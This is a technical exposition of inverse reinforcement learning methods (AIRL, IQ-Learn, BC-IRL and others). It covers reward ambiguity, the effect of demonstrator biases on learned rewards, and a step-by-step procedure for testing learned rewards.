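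Guided cost learning, an early method of this kind by Finn and colleagues (2016), estimates the sum of exp(R) over all paths, where R is a path's total reward. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as sampling paths from a policy, dividing each exp(R) by the probability of sampling that path, and averaging the results. In the running example, a uniform policy samples each of the four paths with probability 1/4, so the single-sample estimates are 10.87, 4, 6.59 and 4. Their average is 6.37, which is the true sum. Long paths make this method unreliable. If the ratio of exp(R) to the sampling probability can vary by 5% at each step, it can vary by a factor of about 130 after 100 steps, and a few samples may dominate the average.

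The more recent method from Zeng and colleagues avoids these ratios and updates the reward without fully solving the planning problem each time. It repeats four steps.

1. Estimate the soft action values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with the softmax of those values.
3. Take one path from the demonstrations and one from the new policy.
4. Raise the rewards collected on the demonstrated path and lower those collected on the policy's own path.

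In the running example, suppose the policy starts uniform. Its soft values, including the entropy bonus, are 1.193 at s1 and 0.943 at s2. One pass through the first two steps gives a policy that goes up with probability 0.562, compared with 0.584 for the exact planner. The average gradient for (a, b, c, d) is (−0.411, −0.151, −0.272, +0.835), close to the exact (−0.427, −0.157, −0.259, +0.843).

Sampling adds much more error than the incomplete planning. With one path per step, the entry for a is either 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. Reducing this to 0.05 takes about 100 paths per step.

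The policy always lags behind the reward. Each policy update shrinks the gap by a factor of γ, but changing the reward widens it in proportion to the size of the change. Zeng and colleagues therefore set the reward step size in proportion to one over the square root of the planned number of reward steps.

They tested the method on simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, giving each algorithm a single demonstration. On the four-legged Ant, their method scored 4,984, compared with 5,926 for the expert and 760 for a policy that copied the expert's actions. The closest competitor, f-IRL, which matches how often the expert visits each state, scored 4,572. On the Humanoid robot, f-IRL and both versions of their method were within 3% of the expert, so the results there are little evidence of which is better.

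### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's. The classifier's probability that an action came from the demonstrator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function. The policy then trains with f as its reward. When the policy matches the demonstrator, the best the classifier can do is guess, so D = 1/2 and f = log π(a|s).

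This differs from the original reward because, with log-sum-exp values and β = 1, log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). If the demonstrator followed the softmax policy for the initial guess in the running example, f would be −0.538 for going up and −0.877 for going down, although the true reward for both is 0. On the original map, this doesn't change how paths rank, because every path's total falls by the same 1.851. But if both moves led to s2 on a new map, they would be equally good, and f would still be 0.339 higher for going up.

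AIRL reduces the problem by using a reward network that depends only on the state, plus a second network that accounts for the part of f that comes from the values. Only the reward network is used on new tasks.

Zeng and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward on one Ant robot and using it to train another with disabled legs. Training on AIRL's reward scored 130, compared with 156 for f-IRL, 188 for their own method and 320 for the true reward. They left AIRL out of the main MuJoCo comparison because it performed badly even after a lot of tuning. In the robot-arm experiments of Szot and colleagues, though, AIRL reached 96% success on the original task. AIRL's results seem to depend heavily on the task and the settings, a common difficulty when two networks train against each other.

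### Inverse soft Q-learning

Inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), published by Garg and colleagues in 2021, learns only the action values. The softmax of Q gives the policy, and turning the usual formula round gives the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where V is the log-sum-exp of Q. There is no planning loop at all, which makes the method fast.

The drawback is that the reward is a small difference between large numbers. At γ = 0.98, a steady reward of 1 per step has a value of 50. If V(s′) is 1% too high, the recovered reward is wrong by 0.49, about half its true size. In the running example, mistakenly raising Q(s1,a) from 1 to 1.1 would also produce a false reward of −0.074 for going up.

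Zeng and colleagues make the same criticism. In their transfer test, IQ-Learn's reward led to a score of about −1. They also found its training unstable, and for two of the five MuJoCo robots they used the higher scores from the original IQ-Learn paper. Their results come from a paper proposing a competing method, but the arithmetic supports the point about rewards. The error matters much less for imitation in the original environment, because the policy uses Q directly.

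### Differentiating through a policy update

BC-IRL, the method of Szot and colleagues, backpropagates through one step of reinforcement learning instead of a complete plan. The program first updates the policy to increase its return under the current reward function. It then compares the updated policy with the demonstrated actions and backpropagates the error through that update to the reward function. This adjusts the reward function so that the same update would have moved the policy closer to the demonstrator.

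Suppose the policy in the running example starts uniform and takes one small policy-gradient step, and the loss is the usual negative log-probability. The log-likelihood gradient for (a, b, c, d) is proportional to (−1, −1, 0, +2). The demonstrator's move down raises the entries for both c and d, and the choice of d then lowers the entry for c by the same amount. The gradient is also proportional to the policy's learning rate, so changing that rate also changes the effective learning rate for the reward.

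The method works only if the policy update uses the reward directly, as in PPO and many model-based methods. SAC and similar algorithms use the reward to train a value estimate and then update the policy from that estimate, so Szot and colleagues rule them out for now. The experiments used one policy update per reward update and continued from the previous policy each time. The gradient therefore takes little compute, but it captures only the reward's effect on the latest policy update.

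In one experiment, BC-IRL and AIRL each learned a reward from 100 demonstrations of a robot arm reaching points inside a 20-centimetre cube. Each reward was then used to train a new policy from scratch on a larger cube. With 40-centimetre sides, the new policy succeeded 100% of the time with BC-IRL's reward and 94% with AIRL's. With 55-centimetre sides, the success rates were 76% and 34%. The original policies, without retraining, succeeded 48% of the time for BC-IRL and 38% for AIRL on the 55-centimetre cube, so transferring the reward helped only BC-IRL at this size.

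A simpler test, in which a point had to move to the centre of a plane, suggests why. Given four demonstrations, BC-IRL learned a reward that rose smoothly towards the centre from every direction, while AIRL's was high only along the demonstrated paths. New policies that started elsewhere ended at a squared distance of 0.04 from the goal with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's, although the AIRL result varied widely over the three seeds. With three times as much training, the policy using AIRL's reward reached 0.08. AIRL's reward therefore peaked near the goal but gave little guidance on how to get there.

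BC-IRL thus favours rewards that are good for teaching a policy, which may differ from what the demonstrator cared about. For example, someone who only wants to reach the centre gains nothing from being halfway there, but a reward for getting closer makes the task easier to learn. A planner that computes complete plans does not need this intermediate reward.

### Matching the method to the problem

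The methods compare as follows on the points that matter most for learning a reward.

| Method | Transitions | Is the learned reward usable elsewhere? | State spaces | Cost of a gradient | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN, GPPN | learned with the reward | no | grids | K layers | value leaks through walls |
| CALVIN | learned, partly from observed moves | partly | grids, including orientation | K layers | preferences may be stored as impossible moves |
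| Differentiable search | known and certain | yes | large maps | one search per decision | only the cheapest routes get a gradient |
| Trajectory optimisation | smooth model, known or learned | yes, if the model's states have a clear meaning | continuous | one optimisation and one linear system | local optima |
| Alternating policy and reward steps | simulator | yes | large or continuous | new sample paths | noise, and a policy that lags |
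| AIRL | simulator | only with a state-only reward and a separate value term | large or continuous | sample paths and classifier training | unstable training |
| IQ-Learn | needed only to recover the reward | poorly | large or continuous | one update of Q | errors in Q become rewards |
| BC-IRL | simulator | yes, for training new policies | large or continuous | backpropagation through a policy update | may learn a teaching aid instead of a preference |

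Soft value iteration remains the best choice when its two requirements hold, because its gradient is exact and nothing but the reward can absorb the error. The other methods are worth their extra complications in these cases:

| Problem | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Known transitions and a table that fits in memory | soft value iteration with log-sum-exp |
| Certain moves, a very large map and demonstrators who nearly always take the best route | differentiable search |
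| Unknown moves on a map built from camera images, where only reaching the target matters | CALVIN |
| Smooth movement with many joints and a good model of the motion | trajectory optimisation |
| Too many states for a table, a simulator, and a reward meant for reuse | alternating policy and reward steps |
| The same, but new policies will start far from the demonstrations | BC-IRL |
| Imitation in the original environment, with no further use for the reward | IQ-Learn |

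## Judging the learned reward

A planner can predict behaviour well even when the reward inside it is useless. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, a learned planner and its learned reward predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions on maps with new walls, more than any other method tested. But an exact planner using the same learned reward collected only 2.6% of the true reward available. This can happen because many rewards produce the same behaviour, because a reward can make up for the planner doing too few backups, or because the planner is a poor model of the demonstrator.

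### Different rewards with the same policy

Choose any number φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to every reward:

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a) + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping, and it does not change the softmax policy from log-sum-exp backups.

1. Try V′(s) = V(s) − φ(s) as the new values. The φ(s′) terms cancel, which leaves Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − φ(s).
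2. Subtracting φ(s) from every action value in a state lowers their log-sum-exp by φ(s). A backup therefore returns V(s) − φ(s) again, so the trial values are a fixed point. When γ is below 1 there is no other.
3. The softmax depends only on differences between action values in the same state, so φ(s) cancels and π′(a|s) = π(a|s).

Gleave and Toyer prove this for an infinite horizon. With a limit of K actions, shaping adds γᴷφ(s_K) − φ(s₀) to a path's return. All paths from the same start share φ(s₀), but φ(s_K) depends on where the path ends, so the potential must be zero after the last action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this condition for potentials that can change from one time step to the next. Terminal states also need a potential of zero.

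In the running example, suppose s1 has a potential of 1 and every other state has 0. The reward for going up then changes from 0 to 1, the reward for action a from 1 to 0, and the reward for action b from 0 to −1. The total reward of every path stays the same, so demonstrations on this map can't be used to distinguish the two rewards. But on the new map from the AIRL example, where both moves lead to s2, the shaped reward would make the planner go up 73% of the time.

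Potentials are also the only source of ambiguity when the transitions, γ and β are known and the policy is known in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for economic choice models in 2002. The ambiguity is still large. A 32 × 32 map with nine actions has 9,216 rewards r(s,a). The policy fixes eight differences per square, or 8,192 numbers, which leaves 1,024 degrees of freedom. Real demonstrations leave more, because they contain no data on places that no one could reach.

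*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that produces a given policy over T steps. At β = 1 it is

rₜ(s,a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) νₜ₊₁(s′),

where ν can be any function with ν_T = 0, and becomes the value function. Setting ν to zero everywhere leaves r = log π(a|s), the same function that AIRL's classifier learns when the policy matches the demonstrator. The planner then reproduces the policy without looking ahead at all. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that sometimes takes every action has a maximum entropy explanation. So when the reward can differ for every state and action, a perfect fit is no evidence that the demonstrator was planning.

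A program can still select one reward by adding a rule, such as setting the reward for one action in each state to a known number or favoring rewards that are mostly zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule and proves how quickly the estimate improves with more data. Such a rule makes the answer unique, but the answer is the demonstrator's reward only if that reward satisfies the rule. For instance, favoring mostly zero rewards suits a task with a single goal, but not terrain where every square has its own penalty.

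### The scale of the reward

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged, as noted earlier, and the same holds for any positive factor c. If the values before a backup are c times the original ones, the action values are too, and the backup gives

V′(s) = (c/β) log Σₐ exp((β/c) × cQ(s,a)) = cV(s).

Since zero times c is zero, this holds for any number of backups that start from zeros. The softmax uses (β/c) × cQ = βQ, so its probabilities do not change.

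Choosing the wrong β is therefore harmless if everything else in the model is right. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about a demonstrator who is more or less random than the planner assumes: the learned reward is the true one multiplied by the ratio of the two inverse temperatures. A wrong β does matter if someone adds the learned reward to another quantity, such as a fuel cost in known units, or if a penalty on large weights or a reward fixed in advance prevents the rescaling.

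This theory does not cover demonstrators who never make mistakes. Their actions show which option is better but not by how much, whereas the size of the difference can be inferred from how often a softmax demonstrator makes mistakes.

### Narrowing the choice

Restricting the reward to one number per state removes most of the freedom. If two such rewards give the same policy when transitions are deterministic, they must satisfy

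r′(s) − r(s) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

for every state s′ that can follow s. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so all the states that can follow s must have the same potential. Gleave and Toyer show that if chains of such shared predecessors link all the states, the potential is the same everywhere and the rewards differ only by a constant.

A grid with four moves and no option to stay fails this test. If its squares are coloured like a checkerboard, every move leads to a square of the other colour, so nothing links the two colours. At γ = 0.98, adding 0.98 to every white square and subtracting 1 from every black one leaves the policy unchanged. The learned map could then show a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the terrain. Adding a "stay" action, as in the rover problem of Pflueger and colleagues, links all the squares.

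*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, points out that even adding a constant to the reward can matter when episodes differ in length. Raising every square's reward makes long routes more attractive. If the goal ends the episode, adding c to the goal's reward and (1 − γ)c to every other square's leaves the policy unchanged, because every route then gains exactly c. Ending an episode can also make a learned reward look better than it is. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a simulated one-legged robot appears to hop competently when it receives the same positive reward at every step until it falls.

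Demonstrations on a second map help identify the reward when it depends on the action. Suppose the rewards for up and down in the running example are also unknown, making six unknowns. The policy on the original map determines three quantities: the difference between a and b, the difference between c and d, and the total advantage of going up. On a second map where both moves lead to s2, the choice at s0 reveals the immediate difference between up and down. Subtracting this from the total advantage gives the difference in value between s1 and s2. The rewards are then determined up to one constant added to both moves and another added to all four final actions. Neither constant changes any choice as long as each episode contains one move and one final action.

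People with different discount factors can provide the same information on a single map. Under the initial guess, the log-odds of going up are 0.339 at γ = 1 and 0.170 at γ = 0.5. Halving γ halves the whole advantage, so all of it must come from later rewards. If going up earned 0.339 immediately and s1 and s2 were equally valuable, the odds would be the same at both discount factors. A researcher rarely knows anyone's discount factor, so collecting demonstrations on different maps is more realistic.

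### A reward that makes up for too few backups

Suppose a corridor has squares numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at square 5. At each step a person moves forward or stays, then collects the reward of the square they are in. The demonstrator moves forward five times. The planner uses log-sum-exp with K = 3 and γ = β = 1, and every reward starts at zero except the goal's.

Three actions from square 0 can reach no farther than square 3, so the planner gives moving and staying equal probabilities there. It also gives them equal probabilities at square 1. The table shows how the first two recorded moves change the rewards, measured by the gradient of the log-likelihood.

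| Recorded move | Square 0 | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From square 0 | −0.875 | +0.375 | +0.375 | +0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| From square 1 | 0 | −0.875 | +0.375 | +0.375 | +0.125 | 0 |
| Total | −0.875 | −0.500 | +0.750 | +0.500 | +0.125 | 0 |

The goal gets no gradient from the first two moves, however large its reward already is. Training fits these moves by rewarding the squares along the way and penalising the ones the demonstrator left. The last three moves start close enough to the goal to raise its reward, but that increase does not make the first two more likely. With K = 5 and all rewards at zero, the first move would raise the goal's reward at a rate of 0.031.

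The extra rewards cause errors when someone later plans with a larger K. Suppose a fork leads to a reward of 2 after five steps on the left, or a reward of 1 after two steps on the right, with no other choices on the way. Demonstrators with β = 1 go left 73% of the time. Suppose also that the model has already learned the correct size of both rewards from demonstrations that start near them. With K = 3, the left reward is beyond the planner's range at the fork, so to predict the 73% correctly the model has to learn rewards adding up to 2 on the first three squares of that route. With K = 5, the same reward function gives the left route a total of 4, and the planner goes left 95% of the time.

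Potential-based shaping can also compensate without this symptom. The reward (1/β) log π(a|s) fits the demonstrations with a single backup, and more backups do not change the policy because all the values stay at zero. This reward would therefore be exposed by changing the map but not by changing K.

### When the planner is the wrong model of the person

Suppose the person in the running example wanted to take a but mistakenly believed that down led to s1. If the planner uses the correct map, the move down is evidence against a, and the log-likelihood gradient for the reward of a is −0.427. The gradient becomes +0.304 when the planner uses the person's mistaken map, so the mistake reverses the direction in which the reward should change.

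Random noise does not account for this kind of mistake. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah explained that if people make the same mistake every time, a softmax model would have to attribute it to chance, like a coin that always lands the same way. Under that model, it is more likely that they wanted the result. Missing information can also make the learned reward wrong. If drivers avoid a street only when a school is closing for the day, and the model's states don't include the time, the learned reward will penalise that street all day.

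In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's reward and way of planning cannot both be learned from the data without further assumptions. For any reward, there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. Shah and colleagues prove this with a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs the observed policy.

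The same problem arises with less artificial planners. The rescaling argument also works for c = −1, so a planner with inverse temperature −β that receives the negative of every reward produces the same policy. More data from the same person therefore cannot distinguish someone who usually chooses well from someone with the opposite preferences who usually chooses badly.

Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, which rules out a separate arbitrary policy for each map. This does not rule out the reversed planner, so they added a second assumption, either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the researcher knows the true reward for some of the tasks.

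### What Shah and colleagues found

Their test used random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven rewarded squares, some of them negative. Twelve simulated demonstrators could move in four directions or stay, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Six of them always took the best action according to their own values:

- The optimal demonstrator had no bias.
- Two discounted the future hyperbolically, which makes a nearby reward unduly tempting. The naive one did not foresee this temptation, while the sophisticated one planned around it.
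- The myopic one looked only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident and underconfident ones misjudged how often their moves would succeed.

The other six had the same values but chose by softmax.

The learned planner was a VIN with 10 iterations. Algorithm 1 trained it on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards for another 1,000. Algorithm 2 had 8,000 policies and no known rewards. It first trained the VIN to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained VINs to imitate either an optimal or a softmax planner and kept them fixed while learning the reward. They also tested exact soft value iteration with log-sum-exp.

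They scored each learned reward by planning optimally with it and measuring the true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The first number in each cell is for the demonstrator without softmax noise, and the second is for the demonstrator with it. All results are averages over 10 runs.

| Demonstrator | VIN, optimal assumed | VIN, softmax assumed | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact soft value iteration |
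|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 87.3 / 8.5 | 73.9 / 90.7 | 86.9 / 91.4 | 88.5 / 91.3 | 98.1 / 8.7 |
| Naive | 86.4 / 52.8 | 74.4 / 77.3 | 91.1 / 98.5 | 87.5 / 75.8 | 96.1 / 47.7 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 / 51.5 | 77.1 / 74.5 | 91.8 / 98.8 | 87.9 / 77.0 | 96.7 / 48.0 |
| Myopic | 82.8 / 77.7 | 77.0 / 90.8 | 81.0 / 95.6 | 82.6 / 91.9 | 87.5 / 83.4 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 / 7.0 | 70.7 / 84.1 | 82.1 / 79.2 | 86.7 / 86.3 | 97.5 / 8.7 |
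| Underconfident | 88.0 / 86.7 | 74.7 / 91.3 | 86.7 / 91.2 | 88.5 / 92.4 | 98.9 / 92.1 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

The main text gives Algorithm 2 a score of 86.2% with the optimal demonstrator, but the detailed results list that score for a variant that trains the planner and the reward in turn.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was smaller than the loss from using an approximate one. This is true for the demonstrators without softmax noise, where exact planning averages 95.8% and Algorithms 1 and 2 average about 87%. With noise, exact planning falls to 48.1%, compared with 92.5% for Algorithm 1 and 85.8% for Algorithm 2. Across all twelve demonstrators, both algorithms have a higher average than exact planning.

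The 8.7% probably arose because the exact planner assumed a demonstrator with little or no noise. The paper does not give the planner's β, but the planner's scores on the six noisy demonstrators suggest this, since they closely follow those of the VIN that assumed optimal behaviour. However, a wrong β alone should only have rescaled the reward. The noisy demonstrators also applied a softmax to values computed with the ordinary maximum, whereas the planner used log-sum-exp throughout. That difference may have contributed, as may training that stopped before the rewards reached the right scale. Noise did not always lead to a poor result, since the exact planner still recovered 92.1% from the noisy underconfident demonstrator.

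A learned reward map can score well even if parts of it are wrong. Shah told Filan that success in these grids depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. He also thought his VIN probably had too few iterations for exact value iteration. A trip between opposite corners takes at least 26 moves, so some of the VINs' errors could come from the kind of compensation seen in the corridor.

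The second set of results measures how well each planner and its reward predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. These are the figures for the optimal demonstrator.

| Method | Actions predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| VIN and reward trained together, no initial training | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| VIN and reward trained in turn, no initial training | 63.0% | −4.2% |
| Algorithm 2 | 63.6% | 88.5% |
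| Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact soft value iteration | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The worst predictor learned the best reward, while the reward learned by the best predictor was almost worthless. Without initial training, nothing made the VIN treat high numbers as desirable, so the reward map only had to work with the VIN itself.

Two details remain unexplained. The score of 2.6% is identical for all twelve demonstrators. This could be a reporting error, although the variant trained in turn failed similarly, which supports the conclusion. The exact planner's 25.7% is barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five actions. Ties between equally good actions lower accuracy for every method, but they cannot explain the gap between 25.7% and the VINs' 62% or more.

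Shah and colleagues acknowledge that all their demonstrators were simulated. Real people may have several biases at once and may plan differently on different tasks.

### How much a wrong model matters

According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward. Work from 2023 found that with continuous actions, even a tiny error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward's parameters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which errors several common models of behaviour can tolerate. It concludes that outside very narrow domains, no one can realistically eliminate ambiguity and wrong assumptions.

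*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more optimistic result. It considers a demonstrator whose behaviour fits a reward slightly different from the true one, and measures the demonstrator's largest loss in any environment considered. A plan based on the learned reward loses only about that much more than it would if the demonstrator were perfect.

The two kinds of result are compatible because a reward can have the wrong numbers and still produce good plans. The optimistic result also requires a single reward to explain the behaviour in every environment. The behaviour of someone who misreads one fork but not another may not meet this condition.

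*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) avoids modelling the mistakes. It needs only an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator's return falls below the best possible, and it keeps every reward consistent with that limit. In the running example, the route down and then d must have a return within ε of the best route's, so the initial guess is kept only if ε is at least 1. Each further demonstrator can rule out more rewards. The result is a set of rewards that always includes a reward of zero everywhere, so someone still has to choose one. The limits also have to come from outside the demonstrations.

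Modeling a specific bias can be more informative if the demonstrator actually has it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers which objects a demonstrator tends to overlook, and shows that this gives systematically different results from ordinary IRL. Its driving test used real traffic scenes, but the demonstrators were trained programs rather than people.

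### A test procedure

1. **Measure the likelihood on new demonstrations.** Hold out whole maps, since neighbouring steps on one route are too similar for a fair test. Report the average negative log-probability per action and compare it with simple alternatives. With nine actions, random choice scores 2.20. Also test a policy that copies actions directly, and a planner whose reward is the same everywhere except at the goal. If the learned reward does not beat that planner, it has probably learned little about the terrain.

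2. **Plan again on changed maps with a separate exact planner.** Move walls, goals and starting points, and use only the learned reward. The planner used in training must not take part if it has learned parts of its own, because the reward may work only with that planner. Compare the routes with demonstrations on the changed maps, or ask an expert to judge them. Include maps where the usual route to a goal is closed, which can expose rewards placed along the route instead of at the goal.

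3. **Measure regret on simulated demonstrators.** Choose a true reward r, simulate demonstrations from it, and run the whole training procedure. If π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward and s₀ is the start, the regret is V\*(s₀) − V^π̂(s₀), with both values computed under r. Take the person who misread the fork and then took d by accident, and suppose that the initial guess was the true reward. After one gradient step of size 1, the best plan under the learned reward is to repeat that route, which earns 0 when 1 was available, so the regret is 1. Use several demonstrators, including ones with too much noise, short foresight and mistaken beliefs, because low regret on demonstrators that match the planner says little about real people.

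4. **Vary K.** Repeat the earlier comparison of K with 2K backups, using the learned reward on the changed maps. If the routes change, the reward may be making up for a short horizon. Then train again with the larger K and compare the two rewards by the routes they produce on the changed maps.

5. **Vary β.** Train again with β halved and doubled. If the softmax model is right, the rewards should roughly double and halve, and the greedy routes should stay the same. A penalty on squared weights has to change as well: divide its coefficient by 4 when the rewards should double, and multiply it by 4 when they should halve. If the routes still change after training has converged, the demonstrators probably do not follow the planner's softmax.

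6. **Repeat with several random seeds.** Shah and colleagues used 10. Do not average the reward maps, because they may differ by a constant or a potential and still give the same policy. Compare the regret and the routes on the changed maps, and report the worst run as well as the average. If all the runs predict the demonstrations equally well but choose different routes on a changed map, the demonstrations do not determine what to do there. More demonstrations on maps like that one would be more useful than further training.
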